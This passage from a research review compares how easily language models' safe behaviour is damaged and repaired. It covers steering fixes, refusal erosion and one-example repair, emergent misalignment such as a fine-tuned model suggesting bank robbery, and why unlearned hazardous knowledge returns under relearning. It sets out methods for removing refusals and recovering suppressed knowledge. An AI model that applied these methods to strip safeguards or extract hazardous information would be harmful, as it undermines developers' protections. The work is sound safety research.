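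The choice of direction still mattered. In the same model, a random direction of equal size gained 14 decisions, and a direction meant for a different type of error lost 17. Li and Li ran a stricter test on three other models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and none of the 59 random directions they tried in each matched the calibrated one. In Qwen3-8B, the calibrated direction changed 38 of 87 errors to the right action, while the best random direction changed eight.

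Steering failed this kind of control in two older models. In Llama-3.1-8B, five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the calibrated one. In Mistral-7B, the calibrated direction produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions, while random directions averaged 29, so almost any disturbance seems to have helped. A net gain without a random control is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found the cause of an error.

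Qwen3-8B was the only one of the three models in the stricter test whose repair Li and Li accepted. The repair broke no correct decisions, but the router acted on only six, too few to rule out a break rate of up to 39% among the correct decisions it acts on. In Phi-3.5, even with a more cautious router, more than half of the correct decisions it acted on still broke.

### Corrections that worked

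Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) show in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* how much depends on choosing when to intervene. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Judging by the rates and counts they report, the model was right about 87% of the time, so breaking 1% of its correct answers would lose more than six times as many answers as fixing 1% of its wrong ones would gain.

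Their method first applies the model's final scoring step to each layer's activations to find which answer that layer favours. If early and late layers favour the same answer and the preference grows, the method strengthens that answer. This can correct an error because the model's written answer sometimes differs from the one its layers favour. If an early preference for "yes" fails to grow, the method pushes against it. It does not intervene in the remaining cases, which make up about 40%.

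The fix rate was 17.7% and the break rate 1.3%, for a net gain of 201 answers. Asking the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% of errors but broke 47.5% of correct answers, for a net loss of 6,206. Some of those breaks may be formatting failures, since a reply without a recognisable answer counted as wrong. When Sakib and colleagues applied their own correction to every case, the break rate among correct "yes" answers rose from 0.1% to 6.4%.

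The method mostly fixed errors where the model was capable of giving the right answer. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the researchers changed the patient's gender in the prompt, but only 4.9% of those that persisted for both genders.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, went further by reading a specific answer from the model's activations. Their prompts listed six pairs of words, added a long block of irrelevant text and then asked for the partner of one word. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could often read the right partner from the model's activations. The researchers then pushed the activations away from the word the model was about to give and towards the word the probe had read. If the two words were the same, the push was zero.

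Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average and by 22 in the six that were not already close to perfect. Training the probe required labelled examples, but the correction never used the right answer. The four models below show how much the effect of the fix and break rates on accuracy can vary.

| Model | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
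| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 67% | 7% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 31% | 36% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 10% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 52% | 6% | 90% |

The second and third models had a higher break rate than fix rate but still improved, because most of their answers were initially wrong. The fourth model had a much higher fix rate than break rate but gained almost nothing.

Ravulapalli and colleagues ran two controls that help explain the earlier failures. Random pushes of the same size fixed only 2% to 18% of errors, so the fixes depended on more than the size of the push. When they replaced the probe's reading with the true answer, no correct answer broke in any model, so the breaks came from the probe's wrong readings. But even with the true answer, they fixed only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder's errors, so editing that layer mostly did not give them control over the model's answer.

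They say that their task differs from those of Roy and colleagues and Basu and colleagues, and that they did not test their method on either. Their task is also unusually favourable, because the prompt contains the right answer, which is a single word.

The right answer can also come from outside the model. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, solve mathematics problems and compared its next-token predictions with those of a much stronger model from the same family. Where the predictions differed sharply, the stronger model supplied that one token and the small model continued. These tokens tended to come early and to involve planning, such as a decision to check an ambiguous phrase in the question.

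Replacing about 4% of the tokens raised average accuracy from 13% to 29%, and replacing about 13% raised it to 52%. Across 400 problems, the method corrected 152 wrong answers and broke three right ones. The small model had few correct answers to lose, but that alone would not produce such a large difference.

When the stronger model supplied 25% of the tokens at random positions, accuracy reached only 26%, less than when it supplied 4% of the tokens at the points of disagreement. The random replacements still doubled the small model's accuracy, because a token from the stronger model carries information about the problem at any position. Random directions in the triage study, by contrast, did not help.

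## Is safe behaviour harder to retrain than to remove?

The strongest evidence against the idea that repair is harder than damage comes from training, which, unlike steering, changes a model's weights. Researchers have restored refusals with far fewer examples than they used to remove them, in one study with a single example. But they mostly measured how often the model refuses harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the repaired model is as useful as before and whether the repair lasts.

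### Ten refusals against a hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied how fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless instructions and helpful answers affects its refusals. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each as released and in two versions with extra safety training. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama, and the results for Qwen were similar.

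| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |

Ten safety examples were enough to return the rate to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000.

The ratios of ten to one and a hundred to one make repair look easier than it is. A hundred examples damaged refusals about as much as 5,000 did, so most of the 5,000 were unnecessary, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether fewer than 100 would be enough. The harmless examples were also unrelated to safety and damaged refusals only as a side effect, whereas every repair example taught the model to refuse.

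The 5,000 examples also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and the repair barely raised it. The version with 256 extra safety examples fell from 66.5% to 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After the fifty safety examples, it refused again but scored only 32.7%. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did much less damage. The MMLU score stayed near 65%, and attack success rose to 24.5% after 100 examples and 58.8% after 5,000.

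Guo and colleagues also recovered some refusals without any training, by making every reply start with an apology. Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. An apology doesn't indicate which requests are harmful, so they conclude that the fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests. The evidence for this would be stronger if they had also tested the apology on harmless requests, since a model that has just apologised may refuse those too.

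### The Fisher account

A few unusual training examples that push the weights against safety can't fully explain the collapse, although this is a common explanation. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety, by one measure, attack success still rose to 54%, compared with 83% for random examples.

They looked instead at how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal as the target reply. For each one they computed a gradient g, which lists how much the log-probability of the refusal changes when each weight changes slightly. They then averaged over the requests, separately for each part of the network:

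F = average of g gᵀ

This matrix estimates the Fisher information. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, gives the sensitivity along the most sensitive direction in the weights. If a model that refuses takes a small step of length α in that direction, then:

change in refusal behaviour ≈ ½λα²

If λ increases 11.2-fold, the same step therefore does 11.2 times as much damage, and a step about 30% as long does as much damage as the full step did before.

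Refusals depended on fewer directions than answers to science questions did. In the baseline model, the most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. Safety training lowered λ about a hundredfold across most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, λ in part of the last MLP layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science, while λ in the middle layers kept falling. Guo and colleagues infer that safety training creates a narrow route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, and that fine-tuning disrupts this route near the output.

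The 11.2-fold increase in λ may simply be a result of the model no longer refusing, rather than the cause. The gradient of a log-probability is small when the model already gives the target reply nearly all the probability, and it tends to be large otherwise. Safety training makes refusals likely, which should shrink λ by itself, especially since the 100 test requests came from the safety training set. Fine-tuning then makes refusals unlikely, which should raise λ again. Accuracy on science questions fell much less, so λ should have risen less there.

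The formula also fits the collapse poorly. A hundredfold drop in λ should have made the safety-trained model hard to disturb, yet training on 100 examples raised its attack success to about 60%. The formula holds only for small training steps, and these may have been too large. But the simpler reading does not explain why the increase was confined to the last layers.

### Copying a refusal between two models

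Guo and colleagues also ran a patching test. They gave the safe model and the fine-tuned model the same harmful request, then copied the residual stream from each model into the other at the position where the reply begins. They measured the result as the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any complying word.

Repair was about as easy as damage in a test that copied the last layer's state between the safe model and the fine-tuned one. Copying it from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin, and copying it the other way made the safe model prefer complying to refusing.

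But a patch at the last layer is almost certain to work, because only a rescaling step and the conversion into word scores come after it. Copying that layer's state more or less copies the first word of the reply. Patching the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit is similar, because it also supplies an answer that the clean run has already computed.

Patches at earlier layers had less effect, which means that the fine-tuned model's later layers still tended towards compliance even when they received the safe model's state. Much of the damage therefore seems to lie in the late layers. When the researchers converted the intermediate states into word scores, support for refusing still grew through the fine-tuned model's middle and late layers, but support for complying grew more. If the tendency to refuse is still present but outweighed, a few examples could plausibly be enough to restore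 refusals.

### Repair with one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the repair to a single example. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then trained them for ten passes on one refusal.

| Model | Original attack success | After harmful training | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
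| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples. It also cut attack success on GPT-4.1 from 96.4% to zero, though OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples.

This comparison is better matched than the one with harmless data, because the damage and the repair both used harmful requests. The hundred-to-one ratio may still understate the difference, since Zhang, He and colleagues did not look for the smallest harmful dataset that would work, which may have far fewer than 100 examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues made three of four models markedly less safe with 13 unsafe examples in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026).

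The single refusal came from a search over 256 candidates, but the choice mattered less than one might expect. Harmful training had raised attack success on Llama-2-7B to 95.2%. The least effective refusal tested lowered it to 16.4%, and three refusals of vaguely worded requests lowered it to 0.3% or less.

Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by the gradient of a refusal, which is the change to the weights that makes the refusal more likely. For each weight matrix, 20 directions held 86% to 95% of the gradient's energy, depending on the model. A short example automatically produces some of this concentration, because each token adds only one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix. Stronger evidence is that the main directions of the gradient from one general refusal overlapped by 75% to 94% with those of the average gradient over the whole set of refusals. Different refusals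 thus change the weights in much the same way, so one can replace many in training.

They also prove that if the loss is sensitive to only about r directions, the number of training steps needed depends on r, not on the number of weights. In their tests, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. The proof assumes a well-behaved loss but nothing specific to refusals, so it would apply equally to harmful training that involved few directions. It can explain why restoring refusals takes few steps, but not why it would take fewer than removing them.

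### Over-refusal and a second attack

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang, He and colleagues ran an over-refusal benchmark, which would show whether the repaired models also turn down harmless requests. This omission matters because the repair did more than restore the old behaviour. Mistral ended at 16.4%, well below the 23.6% it started from.

Llama-2-7B scored 7.16 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, both before it was fine-tuned on database queries and after it was then repaired with one refusal. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that refused everything would fail the test. But MT-Bench is not designed to test for over-refusal, which requires harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a related experiment, Zhang, He and colleagues edited the weights directly along the directions of the refusal gradient. When they made the edit too strong, the model began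 to reject ordinary requests.

Guo and colleagues provide weaker evidence on this point. Their tests of general ability are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options, so a model that would refuse to write an answer could still score well.

Neither study attacked a repaired model a second time. If ten examples can restore refusals and another ten can remove them again, the repair is easy but offers little protection. The restored refusals may also be shallow. In one sample reply, the repaired Llama-3.1-8B refused a dangerous request in almost the same words as its single training example, whereas the original model had explained why it would not help.

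### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory that bears on how long such repairs last. It starts from an alignment score:

S = average probability, over all prompts, that the model gives an aligned reply

"Aligned" means whatever a chosen judge accepts, so the theory covers refusals but also, for example, a positive tone in film reviews.

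For a single prompt, let π⁺ be the probability of an aligned reply and π⁻ = 1 − π⁺ the probability of a misaligned one. In the simplest case, the reply depends on one choice between two options. If training raises the internal score of the aligned option, relative to the other, by a small amount Δz, then:

change in π⁺ ≈ π⁺π⁻ × Δz

The factor π⁺π⁻ is the slope of the S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities. It equals 0.25 when the model is evenly split between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and about 0.01 when the model is aligned 99% of the time. The same small change in score therefore shifts the probabilities about 25 times as much in the first case as in the second.

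Fine-tuning raises the scores of the tokens in the training examples and lowers the scores of the tokens the model would have written itself. Huang and colleagues separate these two effects. The driving force comes from the training examples, and it is positive when they look more like the model's aligned replies than like its misaligned ones. The rebound force comes from the model's own habits. In a simplified version of the theory, where changing one token's score affects no other token or prompt, it is:

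rebound force = −π⁺C⁺ + π⁻C⁻

Here C⁺ measures how concentrated the model's aligned replies are. To calculate it, one takes the probability of each possible token among those replies, squares it and adds up the squares. C⁻ is the same quantity for misaligned replies. The two forces then combine:

change in S ∝ π⁺π⁻ × (driving force + rebound force)

Suppose the training data is unrelated to alignment, so the driving force is zero, and that C⁺ and C⁻ both equal C.

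| Probability of an aligned reply | Rebound force | Rebound force × π⁺π⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.98C | −0.010C |
| 0.80 | −0.60C | −0.096C |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | +0.60C | +0.096C |
| 0.01 | +0.98C | +0.010C |

Training on unrelated text makes a model's usual replies less likely, whether it usually refuses harmful requests or complies with them. An aligned model therefore drifts towards misalignment as fast as a misaligned one drifts towards alignment. The push away from the usual replies is strongest when the model almost always gives one kind of reply, but such a model changes slowly at first because π⁺π⁻ is so small.

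In this theory, any advantage that damage has over repair must come from the training data or from a difference between C⁺ and C⁻. If a model always begins its refusals with the same token, C⁺ at that position is 1. If it uses four different first tokens equally often, C⁺ is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25, so the pull away from refusing is a quarter as strong.

To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed template to many styles, and then trained them on either harmful answers or ordinary instructions. Comparing models at the same level of safety, they found that those trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster with both kinds of data. Repair with a single refusal is about as narrow as training can get, so the theory suggests it should be unusually easy to undo.

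In two-stage experiments, reversing the training also quickly undid the first stage, whether that stage had made the models safe or misaligned and however long it had lasted. This rebound supports the theory only indirectly, because Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces in models of this size. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

### Learning the same behaviour twice

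In a third stage, Huang and colleagues trained the models on the first stage's data again. The models' alignment scores had all fallen back to about where they were before any of this training, but the longer a model had trained in the first stage, the faster it relearned the behaviour.

Earlier training therefore affects the model in a way that the score does not measure. The proposed explanation is that earlier training changes the words the model uses when it does give an aligned reply. Those words then match the training data better, which strengthens the driving force. Elasticity, a pull back towards a model's original training, would not by itself explain why the length of the first stage matters.

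This may partly explain why so few refusals were enough in the repair experiments. The models had already been through safety training, so they were relearning a behaviour. A developer who wanted to add refusals to a model that had never had any might need many more examples. The same effect also helps anyone who wants to bring bad behaviour back. Huang and colleagues found that models they had misaligned and then repaired became misaligned again after a few more steps of harmful training. They advise developers not to judge a repair by behaviour alone.

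### Reversing emergent misalignment

The misalignment in that experiment was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, for example, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-4o model on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

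Like the damage, the repair spreads well beyond the subject of the training data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its replies to their test questions were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

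"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" identifies a likely reason for this inside the model. A sparse autoencoder revealed a "toxic persona" feature that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. If so, the bad examples only had to make an existing character more prominent, and the good ones less prominent, without teaching the model anything new.

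Creating the misalignment seems to have taken more data than reversing it. In mixtures of 6,000 good and bad examples, the misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. That is at least 1,500 bad examples, whereas the repair took about 140 good ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the good examples in each mixture counteracted the bad ones.

The repair was incomplete. On a broader set of tests, every misaligned behaviour became less common, but some did not return to their original level within 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also went on writing insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly stops bad behaviour from spreading, without removing the original behaviour.

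Other models show the same pattern. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired each of 12 kinds of misaligning data with each of 12 kinds of realigning data in three open models. Misalignment was low after training on most kinds of realigning data, whichever kind of data had caused it. The speed of these repairs is less certain, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that near-immediate realignment was largely an artifact of response length.

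Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, examined which training data repairs a misaligned model. Training on bad medical advice had made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model give misaligned answers to 28.5% of general questions. Epifano then continued training the model for 107 steps on one of three datasets of equal size.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
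| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |

Training on ordinary chat removed almost half of the misalignment. Rebound would produce such an effect, but helpful chat also resembles aligned replies, so it probably also trains the model towards them to some extent. Training on correct medical answers worked much better, even when they answered different questions from the ones that had caused the damage. Someone repairing a model may therefore not need to know exactly which examples caused the problem.

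The model's medical answers did not fully recover in quality. The original model scored 85.5 out of 100, and the two medically repaired models ended 10.5 and 12.8 points lower. Epifano did not test whether the repair would survive more training, but cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which benign training hid misalignment that prompts resembling the harmful data could still trigger.

### Five rounds of damage and repair

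Zhang, Li and colleagues went furthest in testing whether repair reverses damage. They compared six fine-tuning methods, first for making models unsafe and then for making them safe again. Making a model unsafe was sometimes difficult. Training on 13 examples had little effect on Gemma-2-9B, and even with 390 examples only one of the six methods made it highly unsafe.

The most effective repair method overall was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. However, it noticeably lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on tests of general ability. Some attempts to realign Gemma models that had resisted the damage even made them less safe.

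Llama-3.1-8B then went through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. With each round, the model was less unsafe after misalignment and less safe after realignment than in the round before. Its general ability also declined modestly.

Differences between the harmful and the safe training data could have caused this drift, so Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with mirrored data. Both halves of each round used the same questions and pairs of replies, and only the preferred reply changed. This is close to the matched comparison that the other studies lack. The mirrored data produced the best realignment of the three datasets they tried, which suggests that some of the earlier difficulty came from the data. But the safe and unsafe states still drifted towards each other over the rounds, and they conclude that the process is not reversible even with the same dataset.

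That conclusion does not show that damage is easier than repair, because both became weaker. The cycle moved the model away from its starting point without favouring either direction. The conclusion is also compatible with the faster relearning that Huang and colleagues found, because they measured how quickly a behaviour returned, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues measured where the model stood at the end of each round. A model could relearn quickly and still level off at a worse score.

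In the study by Zhang, He and colleagues, training on one refusal restored Llama-3.1-8B's safe behaviour. In the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, 500 preference pairs from one of the realignment datasets lowered the same model's share of unsafe replies only from 74% to 63%. This difference is still puzzling, though the tests explain some of it. Before any tampering, the model gave unsafe replies to 1.5% of requests in the first study's test and 35% in the second's. The second test is stricter and includes questions about law, money and health, where safe and unsafe replies are harder to tell apart. The training data also differed, since a refusal shows the model exactly what to write, while a preference pair only shows that one reply is safer than another. One example may be enough to bring back the habit of refusing obviously harmful requests, but not the finer judgement that the stricter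 test requires.

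## Why does unlearned knowledge come back so quickly?

In the ablation experiments, switching off a few components easily broke a behaviour, and restoring only one of them rarely brought it back. By contrast, when developers train a model to forget something, lasting removal is hard and the original behaviour returns easily, sometimes after training on text that does not contain the forgotten facts. Most unlearning methods seem to block access to knowledge while leaving much of it in the weights.

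### The ideal of a model that never saw the data

An unlearning request divides the data in two. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as someone's private details or facts that would help build a weapon. The retain set represents what it should keep. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as though it had never been trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that data would achieve this, but it costs too much for a large model, so most methods try to approximate the result.

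Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, state the ideal formally. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different weights. For every set S of possible weights, they require that:

probability that the unlearned weights fall in S ≤ e^ε × probability that the retrained weights fall in S + ζ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and ζ are both zero, nobody can tell from the weights which model is which. If ε is 0.1 and ζ is zero, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely for one model than for the other.

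Removing training examples does not always remove the knowledge they contain, because a model that never saw one article about a virus may learn the same facts from another. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) therefore distinguishes "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from unlearning a whole concept or ability.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines the removal of a single fact without referring to retraining. A method has removed a fact only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different, but the weights after successful unlearning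 would not, so nobody could recover the year from them by any means.

### What the main methods change

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It minimises:

loss = average log-probability of the forget text

Gradient ascent makes the forget text less likely, but its loss has no lower limit, so training never reaches a natural stopping point. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, it multiplied perplexity on the hazardous subjects by about 10⁷² and on ordinary text by about a thousand. Gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set to protect other abilities, but in the same tests it still multiplied perplexity on ordinary text by about a hundred.

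Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget text as a reply that the model should disprefer. It pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but eases off as the text becomes unlikely. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its update as the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight, which is equivalent to:

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

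Here r is the probability that the current model gives the text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls how quickly the weight falls as r falls. The weight starts at 1. If β is 1, it falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as it was originally, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely.

Representation misdirection (RMU) changes activations instead of word probabilities. It drives the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector on forget text and holds them near their original values on retain text. The later layers then receive something close to noise when a forbidden subject comes up. A related method, MLP Breaking, makes the output of MLP layers on forget text point at right angles to the original output.

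All of these objectives reward a change in what the model computes or writes. Blocking access to a fact satisfies them as well as erasing it does, and probably requires a smaller change to the weights. Inspecting the activations does not show which has happened. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes fail to read the answers from RMU models, but jailbreak prompts can still extract them.

### The relearning test and its control

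To test whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it, researchers can retrain the model on the forget set and count the steps until its accuracy returns. If accuracy returns after 100 steps, the training may have uncovered hidden knowledge or taught the facts again. Only a comparison with a model that never knew the facts could show which.

Deeb and Roger's design avoids teaching the model the answers it is tested on. They apply unlearning to a set of facts, then split the set at random into two parts, T and V. They retrain the model on T and test it on V. The facts must be independent, like the dates of unrelated events, so that nobody could work out V from T. As an essential control, training on T must not raise accuracy on V in a model that never learned either part. If that holds, any accuracy that returns on V must come from information that was still in the weights.

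They tested Llama 3 8B on the years of twentieth-century events, on general-knowledge subjects from MMLU, and on WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They measured:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

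The recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. This figure somewhat overstates how badly unlearning failed, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, which counts as a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% then means a score of 53%, which is about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

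The denominator matters because retraining can improve a model in ways other than recovering hidden facts. In Xiao and colleagues' more recent tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 64.0% of biology questions correctly before gradient ascent, 29.0% after it and 69.0% after retraining on other questions. The final score was higher than the original, so the retraining must have taught the model something, perhaps the question format or some general biology. With the untouched original as the baseline, the model would seem to have recovered 114% of what it lost.

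The review by Zhang, Xia and colleagues uses the other reference point, a model retrained without the data. On a small image-recognition task, they tried to recover one class of images with limited changes to the weights. Of the three approximate unlearning methods they tested, only ordinary fine-tuning left a model that responded much like the retrained one.

These results go against the idea that removing a behaviour is generally easier than building it, because suppressing the answers is easy but the suppression doesn't last. Refusals also return quickly after harmful training, although in that case developers wanted the behaviour that returned.

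### Why relearning one fact revives another

Researchers saw this effect in neural networks long before language models existed. In *Learning and relearning in Boltzmann machines* (1986), Hinton and Sejnowski trained a small network to link written words to meanings, damaged it, and retrained it on some of the pairs. Its performance on the other pairs recovered too. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* repeats the experiment with a network of 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 30 outputs. It trains the network on 20 random pairs, sets half the weights to zero, and retrains the network on 18 of the pairs. Accuracy on the other two partly recovers.

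Because the pairs are random, the 18 contain no information about the other two. The explanation is that the network stores every pair across the same weights. A single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is enough to show how this works. Suppose it has learned two items, A and B. Their input vectors have length 1 and an overlap of c, where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they are identical. Damage then shifts the weights in a random direction. Retraining on A moves the weights along A's input vector until A's output is right again, so that:

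new error on B = old error on B − c × old error on A

The same shift caused both errors, so they are correlated, and correcting one tends to reduce the other. On average, the squared error on B falls by a fraction c², where c is the overlap. With an overlap of 0.6, it falls by 36% without any retraining on B.

The control, an untrained unit, gives the opposite result. Its weights all start at zero, and the correct answers for A and B are chosen independently at random around zero. Training it on A alone raises its expected squared error on B by 36%, because what it learns about A interferes with B. This interference comes from the same overlap that helps a damaged unit recover.

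Deliberate unlearning can make the effect stronger than random damage. If it lowers the outputs for both items by taking equal steps along their two input vectors, the errors have the same size and sign, and correcting A removes 60% of the error on B, or 84% of the squared error. Shared weights are enough to cause this without elasticity. A transformer is far more complicated than one linear unit, but it also stores many facts in shared weights, and one round of unlearning usually suppresses many of them at once.

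Stone and Jupp prove in *Free-Lunch Learning* that when a network stores associations across shared weights, relearning some forgotten associations necessarily helps recover others. The term "free-lunch learning" comes from a similar effect in people, who can recover some words of a forgotten language by relearning others. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) applied the idea to rehabilitation after brain injury, asking how much retraining on some items improves others, and which items therapists should choose for the greatest benefit. The same effect is a problem for unlearning, because retraining on some of the removed knowledge can bring back the rest.

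### Which harmless texts bring knowledge back?

If shared weights explain the recovery, relearning should work best with data that uses the same weights as the forgotten facts, presumably text on the same subject. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that includes harmless relearning texts at three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, these were a description of the main character, general material about wizards and magic, and *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text. The model seemed to recover more when the text was closer in subject to the books.

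Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The three sets of texts differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more updates. When they trained the model for the same number of updates on each set and recorded its best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, *lorem ipsum* worked about as well as the other two sets.

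Nonsense text cannot teach a model about Harry Potter, so any real recovery must come from knowledge still in the weights. However, the score measured how much wording the answers shared with the original model's answers, so it may have risen partly because the damaged model was writing fluent sentences again.

Their main experiment used a stricter measure. They took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of them. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth, and an answer counted only if it contained the exact name. They then compared two kinds of relearning data:

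| Relearning data | Contains the forgotten names | Same sentence pattern as the target questions |
|---|---|---|
| Other questions about the forgotten authors | Yes | No |
| Name questions about different authors | No | Yes |

Retraining on name questions about different authors consistently brought back more of the unlearned names than retraining on other questions about the same authors, under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author questions revived no names even with long retraining, whereas the name questions about different authors worked within a few updates, even though only the same-author questions contained the unlearned names. Those names are too specific to guess, so the model must still have stored them.

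The knowledge appears to come back quickly because unlearning had suppressed the opening words of the answers more than the names. Every answer began with nearly the same words, "The full name of the author", and ended with a different name. Yoon and colleagues found that during unlearning, the loss rose faster on the repeated words than on the names. The model had become unlikely to begin the sentence, so it rarely reached the name. Training on other authors restored the opening, and the model then produced the names again.

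To prevent this, they paraphrased the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. The losses on the repeated words and on the names then rose together. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, no names returned during relearning. The average score on retained authors also improved, from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the protection may come from the relearning questions, which still followed the original pattern and so resembled the paraphrased forget set much less. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest caution, because facts learned in fine-tuning, as these were, may be easier to unlearn robustly than facts learned in pretraining.

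Yoon and colleagues found that safety training did far worse than unlearning when they used it for the same purpose. It taught the model to refuse the questions, but similar questions about other authors soon undid the refusals.

### Which internal changes does relearning reverse?

Xiao and colleagues looked for the shared part of unlearning in the activations. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations varied most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor components.

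They explain this with a simplified model in which the network responds linearly to small weight changes:

share of the change that relearning reverses ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × steps)

Here c is a constant and the variance is the component's. If relearning reverses 90% of the change along one component, the same number of steps reverses only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Reaching 90% there would take a hundred times as many steps. Dominant components carry patterns common to many facts, so training on any of those facts restores the patterns. Minor components tend to carry details specific to one fact, which training on other facts can't restore.

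Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to change the minor ones. They combined it with CIR, an earlier method that filters common directions out of the weight updates. The table shows results on the cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, and on MMLU, where it scored 65.1%. The relearning test follows Deeb and Roger's design.

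| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
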